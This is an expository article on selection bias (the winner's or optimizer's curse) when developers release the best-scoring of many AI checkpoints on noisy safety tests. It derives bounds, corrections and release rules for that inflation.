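# Selection bias when the safest of many candidate AI systems is chosen on noisy safety scores

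## Why the best of several safety scores is too high

Selection bias arises in AI safety testing when a developer tests several versions of a system and releases the one with the best score. Every score depends partly on luck, and the version with the best score has usually had good luck, so its score tends to overstate how safely it behaves. This happens even when nobody cheats and each score, taken alone, is right on average. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

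### How a safety score arises

A safety test gives a system a set of items, say 400 requests for help with something harmful. A judge (a person, a fixed rule or another AI model) marks each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and the safety score is the share of acceptable responses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report that accompanied the model in July 2026, gives the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests, along with the rate of needless refusals of benign ones.

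Some tests count failures instead. An attack success rate is the share of hostile prompts that draw a harmful response, so the developer looks for the lowest rate. The lowest of several attack success rates tends to be too low for the same reason that the highest of several safety scores tends to be too high.

The 400 items represent a much larger pool of requests that the developer could have used. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" and aims to estimate the average score over that population. For a safety test, that average is the system's true safety, meaning the score it would get on unlimited items from the same source, judged in the same way. If the judge always passes a certain kind of bad response, true safety in this sense includes that mistake, and adding more items won't reveal it.

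Noise is the random difference between a system's safety score and its true safety. Some of it comes from which test items are drawn, since one set of 400 may be easier than another. Some comes from the system itself, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test results, two runs of one model can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two different models.

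The usual measure of noise is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true value over many repetitions of the test. For items marked pass or fail, Miller gives the textbook formula √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. If a system's true safety rate is 95% and it is tested on 400 items, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or about 1.09 percentage points. About 95% of its scores on repeated tests would fall within two standard errors of the true rate, between roughly 93% and 97%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because n is under a square root.

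The formula assumes that the items are independent draws. When items come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, each new item adds less information than an independent one would. For Anthropic models, Miller found that accounting for the groups made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test and just over three times as large on another. A safety test built from a few dozen harmful requests, each reworded ten ways, could have the same problem.

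### Where the candidates come from

A developer usually has more than one system to test. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, and a later one is not always safer than an earlier one. The developer may also repeat the training with different data or settings, or keep the model fixed and vary the instructions it receives before each conversation. Any version that could be released is a candidate.

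*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software tools that generate many candidate prompts or program variants around one base model, score them all on a set of examples, and refine or select among them. The winner's curse arises because the developer uses the same examples both to measure the candidates and to choose which one to keep.

The example used from here on has 20 checkpoints. Each is truly safe on 95% of items, but the developer does not know that they are equally safe. The developer scores each checkpoint on its own fresh set of 400 items, so the errors in the scores are independent. Each score has a standard error of 1.09 points. The developer then picks the checkpoint with the highest score and reports that score.

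### Two candidates, then twenty

The bias appears with as few as two checkpoints. Suppose both have a true score of 95% and, to keep the arithmetic short, that noise independently makes each measured score either one standard error too high (96.1%) or one standard error too low (93.9%), with equal chances. Each score is right on average. There are four equally likely outcomes: both scores are high, only the first is high, only the second is high, or both are low. The better score is 96.1% in three of these cases and 93.9% in one, so it averages about 95.5%. A developer who reports the better score therefore overstates the checkpoint's safety by about half a point on average.

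Choosing the higher score adds no new error to either score, but it tends to pick the checkpoint whose error was upward. Over the same four cases, the rejected checkpoint's score averages about 94.5%, which is too low by as much as the winner's is too high. Without the choice, neither score would be biased.

This high-or-low illustration follows one in *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which also calculates the size of the effect when the noise is normally distributed (bell-shaped) and the options have equal true value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints those figures for up to ten options. The table below gives some of them in points for the checkpoint example, along with the result of the same calculation for 20 options.

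| Checkpoints compared | Average overstatement, in standard errors | In percentage points | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 95.6% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 95.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.3 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7 | 96.7% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.0 | 97.0% |

With 20 checkpoints, the winner scores about 97%, although nothing in the pool is safer than 95%. (An exact calculation from pass and fail counts, without the bell curve, gives 96.9%.) The excess grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. Going from one to two adds 0.6 points, while going from ten to 20 adds less than 0.4. A textbook passage by Russell and Norvig, which the blogger lukeprog quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, gives an excess of around two standard errors for 30 options, which is hardly more than for 20.

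A two-point error in a score of about 97% is large relative to the failure rate. A checkpoint that is truly safe on 95% of items fails 20 times in 400 on average, but the winning checkpoint's test shows about 12 failures. A reader of the report would conclude that the system misbehaves about once in 32 requests, when the true figure is once in 20.

Any one checkpoint has less than a 4% chance of scoring 97% or higher, which means 12 or fewer failures. The chance that at least one of 20 checkpoints does so is slightly more than 50%. The highest score would be 95% or lower only if all 20 checkpoints scored 95% or lower, and the chance of that is about three in a million.

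An ordinary error bar does not correct for this selection. A developer who sees 388 acceptable responses out of 400 would compute a 95% confidence interval from 95.3% to 98.7%, which excludes the true value of 95%. In the example, the interval misses the true value in about seven repetitions out of ten, whereas a sound 95% interval would miss it in one out of 20. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that in public rankings of language models, each model's score is unbiased, but sorting the scores adds a selection effect that no single model's standard error captures. They define the winner's bias as the expected difference between the top-ranked model's observed score and its true score. For safety scores, this bias is the optimism of the reported result, which is about two points in the example.

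None of this depends on the checkpoints being equally safe, or on bell-shaped noise. Smith and Winkler prove that the optimism can never be negative when every score is unbiased, and Ben-Haim's version of the proof takes two steps. Compare the chosen candidate with the one that is truly safest, whichever that is. The chosen candidate's score is at least as high as the safest candidate's score, because the developer picked the highest. Its true safety is at most equal to the safest candidate's true safety, by the meaning of "safest". So the overstatement for the chosen candidate is always at least as large as the overstatement for the safest one:

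score(chosen) − truth(chosen) ≥ score(safest) − truth(safest)

The right-hand side averages zero over repeated tests, because the safest candidate is the same every time and its score is unbiased. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if noise sometimes lifts another candidate's score above that of the safest.

### From oil leases to decision analysis

Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three Atlantic Richfield engineers who tried in 1971 to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so badly. They wrote that the Gulf had returned "something less than the local credit union" since 1950. Several companies bid for the same tract, each relying on its own experts' estimate of how much oil it held. Even if those estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one tends to win, and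 that estimate is probably too high, so the engineers thought a bidder should feel ill after winning against 50 rivals.

Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. In the first, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the second, milder form, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, which can happen even when the purchase is profitable. Only the milder form applies to choosing a checkpoint, because nobody bids and the harm comes from expecting the checkpoint to be safer than it is.

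Making each safety test a little pessimistic may not stop the best score from being too high, because selection can more than cancel a downward bias in the individual estimates. Thaler reports an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson held 48 auctions where business students bid on jars worth $8. The students' guesses of the value averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

Decision analysts found the same problem in choices made without rival bidders. Harrison and March (1984) used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between an option's actual value and the decision maker's estimate. Smith and Winkler showed that this surprise is negative on average whenever someone picks the option with the highest estimate, and named the result the optimizer's curse. Their setting is closer to a release decision than an auction is, since one organisation scores all the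 options. The developer also has an advantage over an oil company in a sealed auction, because it sees all 20 scores and knows how many there were.

### Three questions about the chosen checkpoint

A reported safety score can be too high even when the developer chose the right candidate and that candidate is safe enough. The right choice among the candidates may also not be safe enough, so the three questions need separate answers. An inflated score therefore doesn't establish that the developer chose badly or that the released system is unsafe, although people who learn of the winner's curse often draw these conclusions.

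In the 20-checkpoint example, the reported score is two points too high, but the choice of checkpoint is not a mistake, because all of them are equally safe. Gelman (2026) stresses in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is the naive estimate of how well the optimizer's decisions will turn out, not the decisions themselves.

When candidates differ, both errors shrink, but at different rates. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values. The original article understated the disappointment because of a mistake in the simulation, so the figures here come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

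| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard errors | Chance of picking the truly best option | Average overstatement, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

With a gap of one standard error, the best option gets the highest score almost three times in four, and the winning score is still inflated by more than half a standard error on average. A developer can therefore be fairly confident of having picked the right checkpoint, but quoting its score would still tend to overstate its safety. In the top row, the "best" option gets the highest score only 33% of the time, but this does no harm because all three options are equally safe.

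Whether the checkpoint is safe enough depends on its true safety, which the developer cannot see, and on the bar the developer sets. Suppose the rule is to release only a system that is safe on at least 96% of items. All 20 checkpoints fall short, since their true safety is 95%. A developer who tested just one of them would release it in error about 21% of the time. If the developer tests all 20 and compares the best score with the bar, that score will pass about 99% of the time, even though the items, the judge and the bar are unchanged. If the bar were 90%, every checkpoint would qualify, so the two-point overestimate would not cause a release in error.

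Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction between which candidate looked best on the examples used in the search and how well the chosen one will do on fresh data. The highest score shows which candidate looked best, but a release decision depends on performance on fresh data. To estimate that, the developer must either retest the winner on items that weren't used to choose it or subtract something from the 97%. The maximal inequality gives an upper limit on the average overstatement, using only the number of candidates and the scale of the noise.

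## The maximal inequality and the correction it gives

The maximal inequality gives an upper limit on the average value of the largest of N random errors. If each error averages zero and has scale σ, the limit is σ√(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The errors do not have to be independent. For the 20 checkpoints, the limit is 2.67 points, while the actual overstatement is about 2.0.

### Sub-Gaussian noise

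The noise ε in one candidate's score is the score minus the candidate's true safety. The standard error has so far described the spread of this noise, but it cannot by itself limit the best of 20 scores, because two kinds of noise with the same standard error can differ widely in how often they produce extreme values, and the best score tends to be extreme.

The moment generating function is more sensitive to extremes. It is the average of exp(λε), where λ is a number of any size. Exponentials grow so fast that, when λ is large, rare upward errors dominate the average. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the average is exactly exp(λ²σ²/2). The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) call zero-average noise sub-Gaussian when its moment generating function never exceeds that of normal noise:

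E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ

Here E stands for the average over repeated tests. The definition also limits how often large errors occur. For positive λ, exp(λε) is larger than exp(λt) whenever ε is larger than t, so its average is at least exp(λt) times the probability that ε exceeds t. Dividing by exp(λt) shows that this probability is at most exp(λ²σ²/2 − λt). Setting λ = t/σ² makes that limit as small as possible:

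P(ε > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2σ²))

Some noise is not sub-Gaussian for any σ. The notes give the example of the Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink so slowly that, in its standard form, the moment generating function does not exist for λ ≥ 1. The noise in safety scores is always sub-Gaussian for some σ, because scores lie between 0 and 100% and the noise is therefore bounded.

### The proof

Let ε₁, …, ε_N be the errors in the N scores, all sub-Gaussian with the same σ, and let M be the largest of them. Take any positive λ.

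1. exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)]. This is Jensen's inequality: the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. For the values 0 and 2, for instance, the exponential of the average is 2.7 and the average of the exponentials is 4.2.
2. E[exp(λM)] ≤ E[exp(λε₁) + … + exp(λε_N)]. The largest error is one of the N errors, so exp(λM) is one of the terms in the sum. The other terms are positive and can only add to it.
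3. E[exp(λε₁) + … + exp(λε_N)] ≤ N exp(λ²σ²/2). The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits each of the N averages.

Together these steps give exp(λE[M]) ≤ N exp(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ leaves

E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λσ²/2

This holds for every positive λ, so the best choice is the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises. With N = 20, λ = 1/σ gives a limit of 3.50σ and λ = 5/σ gives 3.10σ. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = √(2 ln N)/σ, at which the two terms are equal and add up to

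E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

For N = 20 this is 2.45σ. The review *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) traces the argument to Pisier (1983).

Replacing the largest term with the whole sum loosens the bound by adding the other candidates' 19 terms. The exponential limits this loosening, because a large λ makes the largest term much bigger than the others. The number of candidates then enters the result only through the square root of its logarithm.

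Step 3 works whether or not the errors are related, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. A developer can therefore run all 20 checkpoints on the same 400 items and keep the same bound, even though a hard set of items would lower every score together. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) analyses the case of several models scored on one shared sequence of items. Sharing items can make the true optimism much smaller than the bound, but the optimism still cannot exceed it.

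### From the largest error to the winner's error

The inequality concerns the largest error, and the developer cares about the error in the chosen candidate's score. The chosen candidate's error is one of the N errors, so it is at most M. It follows that

E[score(chosen) − truth(chosen)] ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* for choosing among versions of an AI agent, where the versions may differ in true ability. The argument also holds however the developer chooses one of the N candidates. For example, the developer might take the second-best scorer because it is cheaper to run, or weigh safety against helpfulness.

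The optimism is largest when the candidates are equally safe. The top scorer is then always the candidate with the largest error, so the optimism equals the average of M. When candidates differ in safety, one with a smaller error may score highest, which can only reduce the optimism. For three options, the bound is 1.48 standard errors whatever the gaps between them. In Smith and Winkler's simulation of three options, the overstatement fell from 0.85 to 0.07 as the gaps widened.

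A related form of the inequality compares the top score with the true safety of the safest candidate, even if a different candidate got the top score. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Expected Soft Maxima of Gaussian Processes* (2026) states that the expected maximum of N sub-Gaussian variables is at most their largest mean plus σ√(2 ln N). In a pool of 20 checkpoints, the top score therefore exceeds the true safety of the safest checkpoint by at most 2.67 points on average.

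Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a more general bound that grows with how much the choice depends on the noise. They measure this dependence with mutual information, I, which is zero when the choice is unrelated to the noise and never exceeds ln N. The average error of the chosen result is at most σ√(2I) in either direction. Picking a checkpoint before the test makes I zero and removes the bias. If the checkpoint is instead picked at random from the five best scorers out of 20, I is at most ln 4, and the bound drops from 2.67 to 1.81 points.

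Russo and Zou's way of counting includes in N every result that could have been selected. In their example, an analyst looks for a link between weight loss and any of 2,000 genes, and the data allow three ways of measuring weight loss. An analyst who fixes the measure in advance has 2,000 candidate results. One who chooses it after looking at the data has 6,000, even if most are never calculated. Similarly, a developer who tests 20 checkpoints and would have released any of them with any of three sets of instructions has 60 candidates. Checkpoints the developer scored and then dropped also count. The bound grows slowly with N, so counting 60 candidates instead of 20 raises it only from 2.67 to 3.12 points.

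However, the list of candidates must not depend on the test results. If a developer reads a checkpoint's failures, patches them and reruns the same items, the new version's error no longer averages zero, and step 3 no longer holds. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) study analyses in which each step depends on earlier results from the same data. The simple remedy is to use a fresh set of items for every step, but the number of items needed then grows in proportion to the number of steps.

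### The scale of the noise for pass/fail items

To use the bound, a developer needs a value of σ for which the noise is sub-Gaussian. The standard error is the natural candidate, and it is valid for upward errors for safety scores above one half. This needs a proof because a distribution's standard deviation is not always a valid sub-Gaussian scale.

Start with one item that a candidate passes with probability p. Its error is 1 − p after a pass and −p after a failure. The logarithm of its moment generating function is

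ψ(λ) = ln(1 − p + p exp(λ)) − λp

Both ψ and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0, so the second derivative determines everything else. Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, writes it out:

ψ″(λ) = p(1 − p) exp(λ) / (1 − p + p exp(λ))²

If we write q = p exp(λ)/(1 − p + p exp(λ)), the expression simplifies to ψ″(λ) = q(1 − q). The number q lies between 0 and 1, equals p when λ is zero, and rises towards 1 as λ increases.

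The product q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, so ψ″ is at most 1/4 everywhere. Integrating twice from zero gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²/8, which is the sub-Gaussian condition with σ = 1/2. This is Hoeffding's lemma for a pass/fail item, and it holds for every p and for errors in both directions.

Now suppose that p is at least one half and λ is positive. Then q is at least p, and because q(1 − q) shrinks as q rises above one half, ψ″(λ) ≤ p(1 − p). Integrating twice gives ψ(λ) ≤ p(1 − p)λ²/2, which is the sub-Gaussian condition with σ = √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of one item. *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) proves the same inequality by another route.

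A safety score is the average of n items. If the items are independent, their moment generating functions multiply, and the logarithm for the whole score is nψ(λ/n). Substituting the two limits on ψ gives two values of σ for the score:

- Hoeffding's value, 1/(2√n), which is always valid.
- The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is valid for upward errors when p is at least one half.

The proof of the maximal inequality used only positive values of λ, so the smaller σ is enough, though it would not be for a claim about errors in both directions. According to *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019), a pass/fail variable meets the two-sided condition with its own standard deviation only when p is exactly one half. The smallest two-sided value of σ² for one item is (1 − 2p)/(2 ln((1 − p)/p)), a formula that *On the sub-Gaussianity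 of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) credits to Kearns and Saul. For 400 items at 95%, the formula gives a σ of 1.95 points, between the standard error of 1.09 and Hoeffding's 2.5.

The one-sided result applies to most safety tests, where candidates behave acceptably far more often than not. It also applies when a developer looks for the lowest attack success rate, provided the true rate is below one half, because underestimating that rate means overestimating the safety score. On a test so hard that candidates pass only 5% of items, the smaller σ is wrong for upward errors, because q(1 − q) rises above p(1 − p) as q increases from 0.05 towards one half. Both Hoeffding's σ and the two-sided formula still hold in that case.

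Independence between items matters, unlike independence between candidates. Suppose the 400 items are 40 harmful requests, each reworded ten ways, and a checkpoint always treats the ten versions alike. The score is then effectively an average of 40 items, so σ is 3.45 points instead of 1.09, and the bound for 20 checkpoints rises to 8.4 points.

The developer does not know p, and the winner's own score is a poor substitute because selection inflates it, which makes the noise look smaller. In the example, using 97% gives a σ of 0.85 points and a bound of 2.09 points, barely above the actual overstatement. The average of all 20 scores does not have this bias and would be close to 95% in the example. If the candidates may differ in safety, the cautious choice is the lowest p that any of them could plausibly have, provided it is at least one half, because σ grows as p falls toward one half.

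### The bound in the checkpoint example

For the 20 checkpoints, multiplying the standard error of 1.09 points by √(2 ln 20), which is 2.45, gives a bound of 2.67 points. With Hoeffding's σ of 2.5 points, the bound is 6.12 points. Both bounds are correct, but a developer who subtracted the larger one would subtract about three times the actual overstatement.

For independent normal noise, the exact average of the largest of N errors is σ ∫ N x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx, integrated from −∞ to ∞. Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The web page *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) shows how to evaluate this integral numerically. The table compares the result with the bound for different pool sizes.

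| Candidates (N) | Exact normal average, in σ | Bound √(2 ln N), in σ | Exact, in points | Bound, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.177 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 1.794 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 2.448 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 3.035 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 3.717 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The bound is about twice the exact value for two candidates, 31% too high for 20 and 15% too high for 1,000. Russo and Zou note that the bound and the exact value approach each other as the number of independent normal candidates grows, so no general bound that uses only N and σ could be much lower for large pools. For a few independent candidates with roughly normal noise, the exact column gives the better correction.

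Subtracting the bound from the winner's score gives an estimate that, on average, does not overstate its safety. In the example, the winner scores about 97.0% on average, and subtracting 2.67 points leaves 94.3%, slightly below the true 95%. Using Hoeffding's σ instead would give 90.9%, making the checkpoint look almost twice as likely to misbehave as it is.

### How many test items keep the optimism small

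A developer who has not yet run the test can turn the bound around. To keep the expected optimism below b, it is enough that √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(2 ln N) ≤ b, which means

n ≥ 2p(1 − p) ln N / b²

With 20 candidates at 95% and b equal to one point, this gives about 2,850 items per candidate. A hundred candidates need about 4,400 items each, and a thousand need about 6,600, so a fiftyfold increase in candidates only slightly more than doubles the items needed for each. Halving b to half a point quadruples the requirement for 20 candidates, to about 11,400 items each. With Hoeffding's σ, 20 candidates need about 15,000 items each even when b is one point.

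These figures are conservative. If the noise is normal and independent across candidates, about 1,660 items, rather than 2,850, would limit the optimism from choosing among 20 candidates to one point. The developer can use the same 2,850 items for every candidate, since the bound allows shared items, but the 20 candidates must still produce 57,000 responses in total.

Tian and colleagues used the bound to decide how often to repeat a test. They changed the software around a fixed language model and scored each version on 48 travel-planning tasks, which measure ability, not safety. The score from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10 to about 30 candidates, the bound was 0.05 to 0.06, more than the 0.035 they treated as a detectable difference. Averaging four runs per candidate halved the bound to 0.025 to 0.030.

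In three rounds that Tian and colleagues report, the version they kept scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they chose it. Fresh runs of the same versions gave 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305, an average drop of 0.030. This exceeds the bound of 0.014 for the two candidates in each round, but is consistent with the inequality, which limits an average over many repetitions. Tian and colleagues picked these three of ten successful rounds as illustrations, and the fresh runs are also noisy.

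Tian and colleagues' σ comes from rerunning the same 48 tasks, so unlike the σ in the checkpoint example, it leaves out the variation due to which tasks are in the set. They used 72 separate tasks to check whether the gains carried over. A developer who estimates σ from reruns of one safety test corrects only for selection on rerun noise. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) covers both sources of noise when each item is drawn independently and the candidate answers it once.

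### From an average to a guarantee

The correction of 2.67 points works on average over many selections, but a release decision concerns a single winner. If the noise is normal and independent, the winning score among 20 equally safe checkpoints overstates that checkpoint's safety by more than 2.67 points in about 13% of selections. A developer who wants the corrected score to overstate safety at most 5% of the time has to subtract more.

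The tail limit from the definition of sub-Gaussian noise supplies the larger figure. Any one error exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)). The probability that at least one of N errors exceeds t is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities, a step known as the union bound, which again needs no independence. So

P(M > t) ≤ N exp(−t²/(2σ²))

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for t gives

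t = σ√(2 ln(N/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's score exceeds its true safety by more than t, so the winner's score doesn't either. Because this bound covers every candidate, the developer may look at all the scores before choosing. This is close to what Rogers and colleagues call simultaneous coverage, in which a set of intervals must all be correct at once.

For 20 checkpoints and δ = 0.05, t is 3.77 points, or 8.65 with Hoeffding's σ. The exact value for independent normal noise is about 3.05. Requiring more certainty by lowering δ to 0.01 raises t only from 3.77 to 4.25 points, because δ, like N, is inside the logarithm.

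A new test of the winner alone needs a smaller margin. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Is Not Learning*, prove this for language models that train on tasks they generate themselves, where each round produces several updated models and the system must decide whether to keep one of them. If the system reuses the scores that picked the update, the limit on the chance of accepting a useless or harmful one contains the factor N. If it tests the chosen update on fresh questions, the factor disappears. For the checkpoint example, a fresh set of 400 items would lower the 5% margin from 3.77 to 2.67 points. (The match with the bound on the average is a coincidence: 1/δ and N both happen to be 20.)

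Using fresh questions without a margin does not give this guarantee. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues accepted any update that scored above the current model on fresh questions, because requiring a margin would have made the system reject more good updates. Across three training systems, the share of accepted updates that were harmful fell from 47–77% to 13–16%.

### A release rule

The developer in the earlier example wants to release only a system that is safe on at least 96% of items. Without a correction, a single checkpoint that is truly safe on 95% of items scores at least 96% about one time in five, and the best of 20 such checkpoints does so about 99 times in 100.

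The corrected rule raises the bar by the margin t. One difficulty is that t depends on the true safety of the candidates, which is the very thing in question. The bar itself can stand in for it. The rule has to guard against candidates whose true safety is below the bar, and among those, a candidate right at the bar has the best chance of reaching any given score. A margin that is large enough for a candidate at the bar is therefore large enough for all the worse ones. With c for the bar, which must be at least one half, the rule is:

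Release the top scorer only if its score is at least c + √(2c(1 − c) ln(N/δ)/n).

The probability of releasing a candidate whose true safety is below c is then at most δ, whatever the mixture of good and bad candidates. For a bar of 96%, 20 candidates, 400 items and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.39 points and the required score is 99.4%, which allows at most two failures. With 2,850 items, the required score falls to 97.3%.

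The table shows how often each rule would release a checkpoint when all 20 have the same true safety and independent scores.

| True safety of all 20 | Plain 96% bar, 400 items | Corrected rule, 400 items | Corrected rule, 2,850 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 97% | over 99.9% | 1% | 99% |
| 98% | over 99.9% | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

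The corrected rule stops the unsafe releases in the top row, but with 400 items it also rejects most pools that are safe enough. A pool in which every checkpoint is safe on 98% of items, two points above the bar, passes only 23% of the time. Passing is even harder when only one of the 20 checkpoints is good. If that checkpoint is truly safe on 99% of items, it stays within the limit of two failures in only 24% of tests. Using more items solves the problem without weakening the guarantee. With 2,850 items, even a single good checkpoint at 98% passes more than 99% of the time.

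The rule is harsh partly because the bound is loose. If all 20 checkpoints were just below 96%, the rule would release one about once in 4,000 repetitions, although δ allows once in 20. The sub-Gaussian limit treats the noise as if it had normal tails, but a score close to 100% has little room to err upwards. Gerbessiotis gives a sharper limit for pass/fail counts, which would allow four failures in 400 at the same δ. A calculation from the exact probabilities would allow five.

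If no checkpoint passes, the developer may train 20 more and try again, which creates another chance of a mistaken release. Yang and colleagues handle repeated rounds by giving each round its own δ and keeping the sum within the total they will accept. A developer who expects up to five rounds could use δ = 0.01 in each, with fresh items each time. The required score on 400 items would then rise from 99.4% to 99.8%, so a checkpoint would need a perfect score to pass.

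## When the bound is too large and when it is too small

In the 20-checkpoint example, the bound is 2.67 points, and the exact expected overstatement for independent normal noise is 2.03. The overstatement may be under half a point if the checkpoints fail on the same items or if one of them is clearly safer than the rest. It may exceed the bound if the developer's value of σ leaves out part of the noise. The correction does not remove systematic errors, such as those of a judge that overlooks harmful answers.

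### Candidates that fail on the same items

When the candidates share errors, the true optimism is smaller, and for normal noise the reduction is easy to calculate. Suppose every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, zero or positive. Each error then splits into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own:

εᵢ = σ√ρ Z₀ + σ√(1 − ρ) Zᵢ

Here Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_N are independent standard normal variables, and Z₀ represents the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set of items. The shared part moves every score equally, so it has no effect on which candidate wins, and it averages zero. The average of the largest error, M, is therefore

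E[M] = √(1 − ρ) × σ E[max(Z₁, …, Z_N)]

With ρ = 0.8, the factor is √0.2 ≈ 0.447, so the overstatement for 20 checkpoints falls from 2.03 points to 0.91. The error shared by all the checkpoints remains in the winner's score and can shift it by a point or more in either direction, but choosing the winner does not bias that error.

A developer can work out ρ from the item-by-item results. If two checkpoints each pass a share p of the items and get different results on a share d of them, then ρ = 1 − d/(2p(1 − p)). The table applies this to the 20 checkpoints.

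| Correlation ρ | Items out of 400 on which two checkpoints differ | Average overstatement, in points | Bound, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 2.03 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 1.44 | 1.89 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.91 | 1.19 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of mathematics, coding and similar skills. On most tests, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about equal to the variance of one score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between them. The tests measured correctness, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of tests.

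Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made the nearest measurement for safety in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave 150 small models the same safety training and measured how often each one failed to refuse each prompt in a large adversarial set. These rates had a correlation of 0.98 between models that shared a base model and differed only in the random seed of their later training, and 0.81 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

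Those figures describe average behaviour over many answers, with sampling noise removed. When each candidate answers each item only once, that noise lowers the correlation. If it makes up half of the variance, a correlation of 0.98 falls to 0.49, close to Wang's rule. Averaging several answers per item therefore reduces optimism both by lowering σ and by raising ρ.

Real pools rarely have a single correlation. For normal noise and equally safe candidates, de la Pena and colleagues give a formula that works for any pattern:

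E[M] = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_N)] / √n

This time the Zs are normal variables with the same variances and covariances as the candidates' results on one item. A developer can estimate these variances and covariances from the table of passes and failures, simulate many sets of Zs and average the largest value in each set. For example, suppose the 20 checkpoints come from four training runs, with a correlation of 0.9 between checkpoints of the same run and 0.5 between checkpoints of different runs. The average overstatement is then about 1.15 points.

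The formula comes from a sum with one term per item. Each term is the expected gain from picking the leader after seeing that item instead of before. The term is zero when the leader is so far ahead that one more item cannot change which system leads, so the bias stops growing once a system has such a lead.

### When one candidate is clearly safer

A checkpoint that is much safer than the others wins in lucky and unlucky tests alike, so its victory says little about its luck. Russo and Zou's bound, σ√(2I), captures this through I, the mutual information between the choice and the scores. When the scores alone determine the choice, I equals the entropy of the winner's identity:

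H = Σ qᵢ ln(1/qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the probability that candidate i wins.

For this case the bound has a short proof. Look only at the tests that candidate i wins. Since exp(λεᵢ) is always positive, its average over those tests is at most its overall average divided by qᵢ. Jensen's inequality and the sub-Gaussian condition then give, for any positive λ,

exp(λE[εᵢ | i wins]) ≤ E[exp(λεᵢ)]/qᵢ ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)/qᵢ

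Taking logarithms and choosing the best λ, as in the proof of the maximal inequality, gives

E[εᵢ | i wins] ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/qᵢ))

The last step averages this bound over the candidates, weighting each by qᵢ. An average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the winner's average error is at most σ√(2H). The proof uses only positive λ, so σ can still be the standard error when pass rates are above one half.

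The entropy H is at most ln N. It is the average of ln(1/q) over winners, which by Jensen's inequality is at most the logarithm of the average of 1/q. That average is the sum of qᵢ × (1/qᵢ), which is at most N. Substituting ln N for H gives the maximal inequality, so the maximal inequality is the worst case, in which all N candidates are equally likely to win.

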